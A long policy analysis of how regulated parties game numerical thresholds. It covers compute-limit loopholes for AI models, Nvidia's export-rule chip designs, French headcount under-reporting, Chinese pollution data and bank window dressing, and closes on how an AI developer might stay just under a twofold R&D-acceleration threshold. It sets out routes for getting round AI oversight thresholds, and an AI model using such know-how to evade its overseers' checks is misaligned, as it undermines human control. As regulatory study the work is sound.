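In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute limit. Writing before California and New York passed their laws, they tested each technique against the EU's AI Act, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting limit of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

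Fine-tuning is the simplest way to avoid a compute limit. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁶, and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but if the law treats the runs separately, neither crosses the limit. Biden's order didn't specify how to count fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already over the limit, so the developer in this example would have stayed exempt.

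Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They base this figure on an older scaling law, in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error varies randomly by about 1 per cent, so 2 per cent is the smallest improvement an observer could confidently detect. Achieving that improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 per cent more. A smaller cut-off would bring in too many models, since the sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

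The problem with this proposal is that it creates a second threshold for developers to stay under. A developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and add 14 per cent of fine-tuning, for a total of 1.08 × 10²⁶ that would not be counted. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that some methods have produced large gains with only 0.1 to 1 per cent more compute.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, and many different companies fine-tune the same model. The argument that fine-tuning takes little compute is weaker now, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements after pre-training were worth up to 5 to 20 times the training compute.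 The EU, California and New York all count fine-tuning now. Cooley warns that fine-tuning could push a model over the limit even if the pre-training run was under it.

The EU is more lenient when a different company modifies a model. That company takes on the duties of the model's provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* mentions fallback thresholds for companies that can't find out the original figure. The Commission chose a high bar to protect small firms, but this also means a company could add 30 per cent to the compute of a model already over the limit without becoming its provider.

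The second technique is to train a new model with help from an old one. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance. Another team made a small language model with a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. Two related methods come from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a new AI agent learns from trained agents but may surpass them. In one study, a kickstarted agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. *Reincarnation* reuses earlier agents' work to train a new one. It cuts the compute needed to match the old agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to beat it by a factor of only 2 to 5.

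A developer could use these methods with a teacher below the limit to produce a better student that is also below it. It could also train a teacher over the limit, keep it private, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this hidden teacher "incognito". They suggest either covering every student whose teacher is over the limit, or lowering the limit tenfold for models made this way. Tenfold is at the high end of the compute savings in the evidence, since a student that outperforms its teacher usually saves much less.

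The first version of New York's law covered any student distilled from a covered model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment, which closed the fine-tuning loophole, removed this clause and so opened a loophole for distillation. California never had such a clause. Both states still cover a teacher that is never released, because they define a covered model by the compute used to build it, and they require large developers to manage the risks of internal use. But developers have to publish a report only when they release a model over the limit, so the public could use the student without ever seeing a report on it or its teacher.

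*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the EU's rules, smaller versions of a general-purpose model keep the original's compute figure for deciding whether they are also general-purpose. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes a teacher model that a developer uses only for research before release. But the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells. A developer and the Commission could easily disagree about whether making training data for a commercial student model is such a process.

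*Model expansion*, the third technique, means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. It saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute, depending on the method. Sometimes the combined total still exceeds the limit, and the developer avoids it only if the regulator counts the parts separately. California and New York address this by counting "other material modifications", and the EU by counting cumulatively. In other cases the method saves enough compute to keep the total below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the limit for expanded models from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵, which none of the three laws does. A regulator who set a separate limit for every efficient method would need a long list of limits, and developers would argue about which one applied.

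The fourth technique moves compute from training to *run time*, when the finished model answers requests. A developer can have the model produce many answers and pick the best, or let it reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient amount of run-time compute cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use around 10¹¹ for each request. If it used 10¹⁴, it could perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁶, although its official training compute would be a tenth of the EU's limit. In mathematics and coding, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

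Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra run-time compute into training compute and adding it to the total, but no current law does this. The EU counts only the run-time compute used to make training data. The first version of New York's law did require developers to test whether a model would be more dangerous when "executed with increased computational resources", but the amended list of duties leaves this out.

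Cost limits this loophole, since a model that uses 1,000 times as much compute per request is very expensive to offer to the public. Cost matters less if a company mainly uses the model for its own research, because it could afford far more compute per request for a few thousand staff than for hundreds of millions of users. The technique therefore suits AI research automation particularly well.

### Has any developer deliberately stayed under?

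There is very little evidence that developers have used loopholes to avoid compute limits. Pistillo and Villalobos call the loopholes they describe "potential" and give no example of a developer using one. This would also be hard to see from outside. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a cluster of models at 9 × 10²⁴ operations would be hard to distinguish from a cluster at 1.5 × 10²⁵.

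Developers also have little reason to game the limit. Heim and Koessler report that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, so a developer that stopped at the limit for two years would end up with a sixteenth of the compute of a rival that kept pace. The duties are mostly testing, publishing and reporting, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wouldn't weaken its best model to avoid these duties and penalties. Smaller developers that are close to the limit anyway have more reason to game it, and would probably be the first to do so.

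Some models that used less compute than expected have simpler explanations. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and good commercial reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning after the initial training run, and could do this faster with a smaller starting model than with another very large one. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary.

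The law doesn't explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 probably still took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the smaller run wouldn't have exempted it in the EU. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's order and California hadn't yet passed SB 53, so the United States had no 10²⁶ threshold to avoid. GPT-5 is therefore a case of ordinary technical change. It is still awkward for compute thresholds, because a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have worried more about the less capable one.

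The better-documented response to compute limits came earlier, while legislators were still writing them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 before California's governor vetoed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed its successor, SB 53, "to address opposition concerns". They excluded models below the compute limit, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. California's Department of Technology will instead review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and make recommendations to the legislature. This procedure is slower and gives companies a regular chance to argue for a limit that suits them.

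### Chips designed to fit the export rules

Chip makers have left a much clearer record than developers. They publish their chips' specifications, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has said that it designs some of its chips to comply with US export rules.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, both needed a licence. The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, while the H100 scored about 15,800 and had links of 900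 GB/s.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the A100's full processing score but links of only 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links also cut to 400 GB/s. The rule covered only chips over its limits on both processing score and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either one, and link speed was cheaper to lower. The three-signal rule described earlier has the same weakness, because it applies only when all three signals are over their limits.

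The slower links did hamper training, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips waiting. But engineers could work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained V3, which competed with leading American models at the time, on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers later described how they had fitted each server with extra network connections to make up for the slower links. This single success shows that the rule left a capable training chip on sale, but not that the restriction was useless, since DeepSeek might have done better with H100s.

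The Bureau rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed, gave the processing score the name *total processing performance* (TPP), and added a second measure called *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now fell under the strictest controls if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

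A middle tier also required the seller to notify the government and wait for its decision. It covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density measure was meant to stop chip makers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones that each stay under the TPP threshold. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. With the same technology, Nvidia could have made a chip of about 240 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,700, just under the first threshold. Three or four of these would have matched the processing power of an H100. The density rule restricts such a chip, so a maker who wants to sell a chip with a TPP above 1,600 has to spread its performance over a much larger area of silicon, which is expensive.

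The new rule immediately covered the A800 and H800, since both had a TPP above 4,800. Nvidia responded with three new chips for China, each just under a different limit in the rule, which is a clear case of bunching. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 line, and a density of 2.9. The L20's TPP of 1,912 is high enough for the second part of the middle tier, but its density of 3.14 is 2 per cent under the cut-off of 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, which is below 1,600, so its density doesn't matter.

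| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | 4,800 |

The change cut the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could sell in China without a licence by 85 per cent, from about 15,800 (the H800) to 2,368 (the H20). For training, a customer would need almost seven H20s to match the raw processing speed of one H800, and would have to buy, power and connect all of them.

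The new rule did much less to limit run-time use. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for large models memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Neither TPP nor density takes memory into account. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and, because the rule no longer measured links, restored the H20's links to 900 GB/s. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, an H20 can read it 57 times a second, compared with 48 for an H100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in late 2023 that the H20 would run large language models more than 20 per cent faster than the H100. The rule also governed where chips went rather than who used them, so Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

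Whether the H20 counts as gaming is debatable. Nvidia broke no rule and published accurate figures. It cut the processing power that the government was trying to keep out of China, which is real avoidance. It also increased memory and link performance, which the rule didn't count, and that is relocation. The cut in processing power reduced China's ability to train large models, while the better memory and links helped with running them, which became more important as developers moved compute from training to run time.

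The government was slow to close the gap. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work in China, she would control it the very next day. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need one for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By then, Chinese customers had been buying the H20 for about a year, after buying the A800 and H800 for a similar period.

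The restriction on the H20 lasted only a few months. In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that the restrictions were helping local rivals take over the Chinese market. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

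The Bureau put this into a rule in January 2026. The 2023 lines still determine whether a chip needs a licence, but the Bureau now reviews applications for China case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s, only just qualifies, which suggests that officials set the new limits to fit existing chips. The rule also adds conditions that don't depend on a chip's specifications, including tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume that the maker sells to American customers. Memory speed is now an official measure, more than two years after Nvidia designed a chip to exploit its absence from the rules. But the TPP limit for case-by-case review is almost nine times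 the limit that the H20 was designed to stay under.

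## How have cut-offs and combined scores fared in other fields?

Nvidia's chips show how one company responded to a few limits. Other regulated fields have far more cases, and some also have a second set of records that researchers can compare with what people reported. French labour law and China's air pollution policy both used a single cut-off. Bank regulators combine many figures into one requirement, both when they score the world's most important banks and when they set how much capital banks must hold against their loans.

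### French firms with 49 employees

For years, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for mass layoffs. In tax records for 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and only 537 declared 50, according to Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, a note for the government policy institute France Stratégie.

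*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using tax records from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant percentage for each 1 per cent increase in size, so a chart with logarithmic scales shows a straight line. In French manufacturing the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above. From about 59 employees it continues at the same slope but lower down. A one-off cost of crossing would explain the bulge and the valley but would matter little to a firm with 500 employees, so the lower line among large firms points to a cost that grows with every worker.

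Garicano and colleagues put that cost at 2.3 per cent of wages, partly offset by a fixed saving worth 0.94 of one worker's annual wage, which they suggest may arise because the paperwork helps firms organise themselves better. A firm that hires its fiftieth worker pays an extra 50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21, or about a fifth of one salary. So a small penalty was enough to produce a large spike, as the theory of bunching predicts when a firm can avoid the penalty by employing only one or two fewer people. The 2.3 per cent estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly firms lose efficiency as they grow, and other plausible assumptions give anything from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent.

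They interpret the spike mainly as firms actually staying small to avoid the law. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. On this reading, productive firms stay too small, and the estimated loss is 3.4 per cent of GDP if French wages can't fall far enough to absorb the cost, and 1.3 per cent if they can. Firms also increased output to some extent without adding workers. Just below the threshold, annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 and investment per worker jumped.

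Garicano and colleagues doubted that employers were lying, because those who did risked fines and prison, and in 2009 the state employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. The researchers also checked whether groups were splitting themselves into small subsidiaries, and found the same break at 50 among firms that belonged to no group.

But employers have to declare each worker separately to the social security system. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recounted the same firms' employees from these declarations, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of all firms declared fewer workers on their tax forms than the social security records showed, even at sizes where they had nothing to gain, which suggests a lot of carelessness. Near 50, the share rose to about 70 per cent.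 Firms with anywhere from 50 to more than 70 actual employees were unusually likely to declare exactly 49.

Firms risked nothing by lying on this line of the form, because the tax office did not use the headcount to calculate tax, and lying helped them escape the labour law. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent at a declared headcount of 50, but did not jump at 50 actual full-time workers, the figure the law used. Unions and employees could see only the declared figure, which was public. The full records were open to an outside auditor appointed by the works council, so staff needed a works council to prove that they were entitled to one. Labour inspectors could ask for the records, but handled only a few dozen disputes a year about staff representation. In one case, workers claimed a share of profits for 2005, and France's highest civil court ruled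 on the claim in 2017. The outcome depended on monthly headcounts such as 50.31 according to the works council's auditor and 49.98 according to the employer's.

This is mismeasurement, and it seems to have delayed the firms' duties more than it limited their growth. Firms that declared 49 employees later grew about as much as those that declared 50 or more. Ten years after under-declaring, a firm was almost as likely to declare 50 or more employees as a firm of the same size that had reported truthfully.

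Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, defend the older reading. They point out that up to 18 per cent of the hours in the social security data are estimates, and that the data leave out agency workers, whom the law counts. Such errors could smooth away a real spike. They also argue that the exact position of the spike hardly matters, because their method, like that of Garicano and colleagues, compares firms well below the threshold with firms well above it. They found fewer innovating firms just below 50 employees, which does look like real avoidance.

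The objection about errors is fair, but it doesn't explain the pattern of false declarations. Random errors should make some firms at 48 appear to declare one worker too many, just as some at 50 appear to declare one too few. Askenazy and colleagues looked for such a mirror image and didn't find it. The most convincing compromise comes from Mikayelyan and colleagues, who also saw no marked pile-up in the social security data but did find slightly too many firms between 30 and 50 employees, growing slightly too slowly. Some employers apparently do hold back, from quite a long way off. The effect is modest, and much smaller than the spike in the tax records suggests. (Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms were growing through subsidiaries, machinery or trainees instead, though they cite older evidence that manufacturers used subcontractors to stay under the line between 1984 and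 2003.)

A 2019 French law changed the rule itself. A firm now crosses a threshold only after five consecutive years above it, and a single calendar year below restarts the count. A firm could have 55 employees for four years and 49 in the fifth, and repeat this indefinitely without legally crossing the threshold of 50. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of the law cited the high estimates of what the threshold costs. If those estimates rest partly on false declarations, then firms that misreported their size helped make the case for a looser rule. The change isn't gaming in this report's sense, since the legislature made it openly and for reasons that many economists shared. Pressure to loosen the rule continues, and in October 2024 the senator Stéphane Sautarel (2024) introduced a bill to raise the threshold to 100.

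The gap in the tax records has narrowed. In 2017, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. By 2022, the figure was 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that employers may be less anxious about the threshold now that they have five years to adapt. Another possible reason they give is that, since 2018, the social security agency has sent each firm its official headcount, which makes it awkward to declare a different one.

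### China's blue-sky days

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, which the central government used to evaluate local officials. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". From 2003, a city needed blue-sky days on at least 80 per cent of days (292 in a normal year) to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city". In 2007, the requirement rose to 85 per cent (311 days). The air was practically the same at 99 and 101, but only a day at 99 helped local officials meet the target.

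In Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, an early press account, the American consultant Steven Andrews described a "blue sky bias" in Chinese air pollution readings, which tended to fall just under the cut-off of 100. Weather, traffic and industry give no reason for readings to be common at 98 and rare at 102, so a sudden drop in their frequency at 100 suggests that somebody adjusted them. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) found such a drop in the figures of 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. The drop was larger after 2003, when a national environmental award began to depend on the number of days at or below 100. Cities that were about to win the award and were close to their target were especially unlikely to report a reading just over 100 in the last quarter of the year. The index was still informative, since it moved with satellite measurements and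 visibility.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, applied a similar test to daily concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities had reported dubious figures at the cut-off. Suspicious readings tended to come on days when they were hardest to detect, which one would not expect from faulty equipment. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year resulted from manipulation. In a year with 280 reported blue-sky days, that would be between 11 and 47 days.

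Tests like these detect only the false readings near the line. If a city took 20 per cent off every reading, its figures would look smooth. The central government later automated the monitors, which made it possible to measure the whole understatement. Cities switched on different dates, and the air doesn't suddenly get dirtier on the day a new monitor starts up, so a jump in the readings that day must come from how people measured before. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of this kind and found that reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher.

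The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, and the estimates were positive in more than 70 per cent of cities. An index of 100 corresponded to 150 micrograms of PM10, so with the average understatement, a day at 170 would have been recorded as 142 and counted as a blue-sky day.

Some of that gap may have come from poor technique rather than fraud, and Greenstone and colleagues call the old data both biased and imperfect. But the understatement was larger in poorer and more polluted cities, and the more polluted ones had more reason to underreport. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased once the accurate readings came out, so the false figures had apparently led residents to protect themselves too little.

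Nearly all the documented gaming here is mismeasurement. The government got better figures by taking measurement away from the officials whose careers depended on the results, without changing the cut-off or adding a second signal. Some tampering continued after automation. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed local environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the automatic samplers.

### The score for globally important banks

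After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital. Capital is the money that shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, decided against a simple cut-off on size. It designed a score with five categories, each with a fifth of the weight:

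- size
- links to other financial companies
- how difficult the bank's services would be to replace
- complexity
- business across borders

The original score had 12 indicators, and a 2018 revision added one more. For each indicator, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total for the large banks in its sample, in hundredths of a per cent. The score is a weighted average of these shares. A bank that reaches 130 points is a "global systemically important bank" and needs extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure of its loans and investments that counts risky ones more heavily. The surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent at 230 points and 2 per cent at 330.

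Even this composite measure ends in a series of cut-offs. Suppose a bank has 233 points and risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion. Shedding 4 points would reduce the capital it needs by $5 billion. One indicator in the score, with a weight of one fifteenth, is the face value of derivatives traded directly with other companies. If the bank has 3 per cent of the sample's total, this indicator contributes 300 ÷ 15 = 20 points, and cutting the contracts by a fifth brings the score down to about 229. Banks can do this cheaply, because they often hold contracts with one another that largely offset each other, and can cancel them without changing their exposure to the market. Like the staff survey in the earlier three-signal example, this indicator is easy to change, and lowering it can make up for others that are harder to change.

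The score was even easier to game because the Committee calculated it from figures at the end of the financial year, so a bank could shrink in late December and grow again in January. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) reached a similar conclusion about banks in the European Union in *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?* In the United States, Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that the largest banks lowered their surcharges mainly by cutting the face value of their derivatives in the fourth quarter.

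The year-end figures were accurate, because the banks really were smaller on 31 December. They had moved business to dates that the score didn't cover, which is relocation in time rather than space. This also distorts the ranking. The score measures each bank's share of the total, so a bank that carries on as normal while its rivals shrink gets a higher score, which gives it a reason to shrink too. If every bank cut everything by the same proportion, no score would change, but customers who needed a bank's services in the last week of December would still have lost out.

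In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report most of the indicators as averages over the year. A bank that cut its derivatives by a fifth for ten days would then lower its annual average by only about half of 1 per cent. To get its 4 points, it would have to keep the contracts off its books all year, and so would actually be smaller. Averaging doesn't change the weights, though, so a bank could still choose whichever indicator is cheapest to reduce.

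### Banks that estimate their own risk

The rules on capital for ordinary lending are older and much more complicated. Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, a bank needed capital of 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The agreement set the weights at 100 per cent for a loan to a business, 50 per cent for a mortgage and zero for a loan to the government of a rich country. All business loans counted the same, so a bank could make riskier ones without needing more capital. The second agreement, in 2004, therefore allowed large banks to estimate the risk of each borrower with their own models, if supervisors approved.

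The most important input is the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the bank makes thousands of these estimates. On the agreement's standard assumptions for a business loan, a default probability of 1.5 per cent gives a risk weight of about 106 per cent. If the bank puts the probability at 1 per cent, the weight falls to about 92 per cent. On a loan of €1 million, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by 13 per cent, from about €84,500 to €73,900.

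Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied what German banks did with this freedom. From 2007, the banks introduced their models one loan portfolio at a time, so the economists could compare loans under the new and old systems at the same time, often to the same firms. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' default estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate. Loans under the new system defaulted more often than loans under the old one, although they had lower risk weights.

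Two findings count against an innocent explanation for the understated risks. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, so their lending staff seem to have had a more accurate view of the risk than their regulatory models gave. The understatement was also greater at banks that gained more from it. An innocent explanation is still possible, because the banks had built their models on data from good years, just before a financial crisis. Mismeasurement is harder to prove here than in the French headcounts, because a borrower's default doesn't show that an estimated 1 per cent risk of default was false.

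In their 2012 paper *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued that regulators were wrong to respond to the complexity of banks with complex rules. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616. Weights estimated from a short history will partly reflect chance, and a rule that leaves more choices to the bank gives it more ways to lower the result.

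Haldane and Madouros preferred the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no risk weights. In their sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, the leverage ratio predicted which banks would fail in the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did. But the leverage ratio was not a binding rule in most countries at the time, so banks had little reason to manipulate it, while they had strong reasons to manipulate their risk weights. By Goodhart's law, the leverage ratio would become less informative once regulators started to enforce it.

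Critics replied that a simple ratio encourages banks to buy riskier assets. Suppose the leverage ratio has to be at least 3 per cent. A bank then needs €3 of capital for €100 of safe mortgages and €3 for €100 of risky business loans, so it might as well choose the loans, which earn more interest. Under risk weights of 35 and 100 per cent, it would need €2.80 for the mortgages and €8 for the loans. On the critics' account, a bank would respond to a leverage limit by keeping its total assets the same and taking more risk, which the ratio doesn't measure.

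Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) tested this in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, using a theoretical model and data on European banks. Banks constrained by the ratio did take somewhat more risk, so the critics were right about the incentive. Critics of simple rules often stop at this finding, but the extra capital more than offset the added risk, and the banks became less likely to get into distress.

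A simple ratio doesn't prevent window dressing either. Many European banks calculated their leverage ratio from figures at the end of each quarter. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) found that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one American market for short-term loans at every quarter-end. The Basel Committee criticised the practice in 2018 and then told large banks to publish daily averages for this kind of lending as well. Banks had exploited the reporting date for both the simple ratio and the score with a dozen indicators, so the same remedy applied to both.

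The third Basel agreement combines simple and complex rules. Banks have to meet both a risk-weighted requirement and a leverage ratio of at least 3 per cent, and failing either is a breach, as under the any-one rule in the earlier example. Each test limits gaming of the other. If a bank understates the risk of €100 of business loans, it can reduce its risk-weighted requirement from €8 to €5 or €4, but the leverage ratio still requires €3 (ignoring some differences in what counts as capital). If it responds to the leverage ratio by buying riskier assets, its risk-weighted requirement goes up. The bank can still game the range in between, which the Committee narrowed in 2017 with an "output floor". When the floor is fully in force, a bank's own models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give.

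### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company is in much the same position as a French employer. It declares its own figure, the declaration triggers its duties, and nobody outside has the records to check it. For example, Anthropic's requirement for an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports applies to models that the company has classed as over its threshold. That rule gives no right of access to an outsider who suspects that the company has wrongly classed a model as under the threshold. French staff had a similar problem, because they needed a works council to show that they should have one.

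The acceleration factor is more like a bank's estimate of default than a headcount. An official can count whether a firm has 49 or 50 employees, but a factor of 1.9 comes from a model that depends on a baseline, a choice of tests and a judgement about causes, and a careful person could have arrived at 2.1. Behn, Haselmann and Vig had thousands of loans to study and could wait to see which ones defaulted, so they could show that banks were understating risk. A developer produces one estimate at a time. If it becomes clear from later models that progress was faster than the company had said, it can plausibly claim an honest mistake.

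All the statistical evidence in these cases depends on large numbers. The French and Chinese studies show that many firms or cities misreported, without proving that any particular one did. That method won't work on a handful of AI companies, but a regulator could watch them much more closely than France can watch every firm with about 50 employees. The closest match is the globally important banks. There are only about 30, and supervisors follow each one continuously, but they still shrank in December.

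AI companies could also exploit timing. A company that assesses its models on set dates could finish its strongest one just afterwards and report the older model's results. Averaging progress over a year or more would make this less useful, but a sudden acceleration would take longer to detect. This trade-off is smaller for banks, since their size rarely doubles within a few months.

Banks also publish accounts that outside auditors have checked against common standards. The audits didn't prevent window dressing, because the figures were true for a date the banks had prepared for. But they did give Behn, Garcia and their co-authors reliable data. AI companies have no agreed standard for recording how much of a research project an AI system did, or what counts as a model generation. Repeating the French comparison for an AI company would require a second record that the company kept for another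 purpose and had no reason to falsify, such as its payroll or computing cluster logs.

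## Could a developer stay just under a limit of twofold acceleration?

METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that it was below that threshold. The two statements are closer than they look, because careful analysts can make different choices that move an estimate near 2 by several tenths.

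### The choices behind the number

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and scores each one on a capability index, a single scale that combines the results of many tests. Before AI contributed much to its research, the index rose between successive models at yearly rates of 11, 12, 18 and 15 points. In the past twelve months it has risen by 28.

The choice of baseline period alone can determine whether the developer stays under the limit. The developer averaged 15 points a year over the last three steps, which gives a factor of 28 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.87. It averaged 14 over all four steps, which gives a factor of 28 ÷ 14, or exactly 2.

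The result also depends on how long an earlier pace had to last to count as sustained. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest rate it kept up over at least three model generations. A shorter requirement would allow a brief fast period to be the baseline. The acceleration is 1.70 when measured against the best two consecutive steps, which average 16.5 points, and 1.56 against the best single step. Even "three generations" is ambiguous, since it could mean three steps or the two steps between three models.

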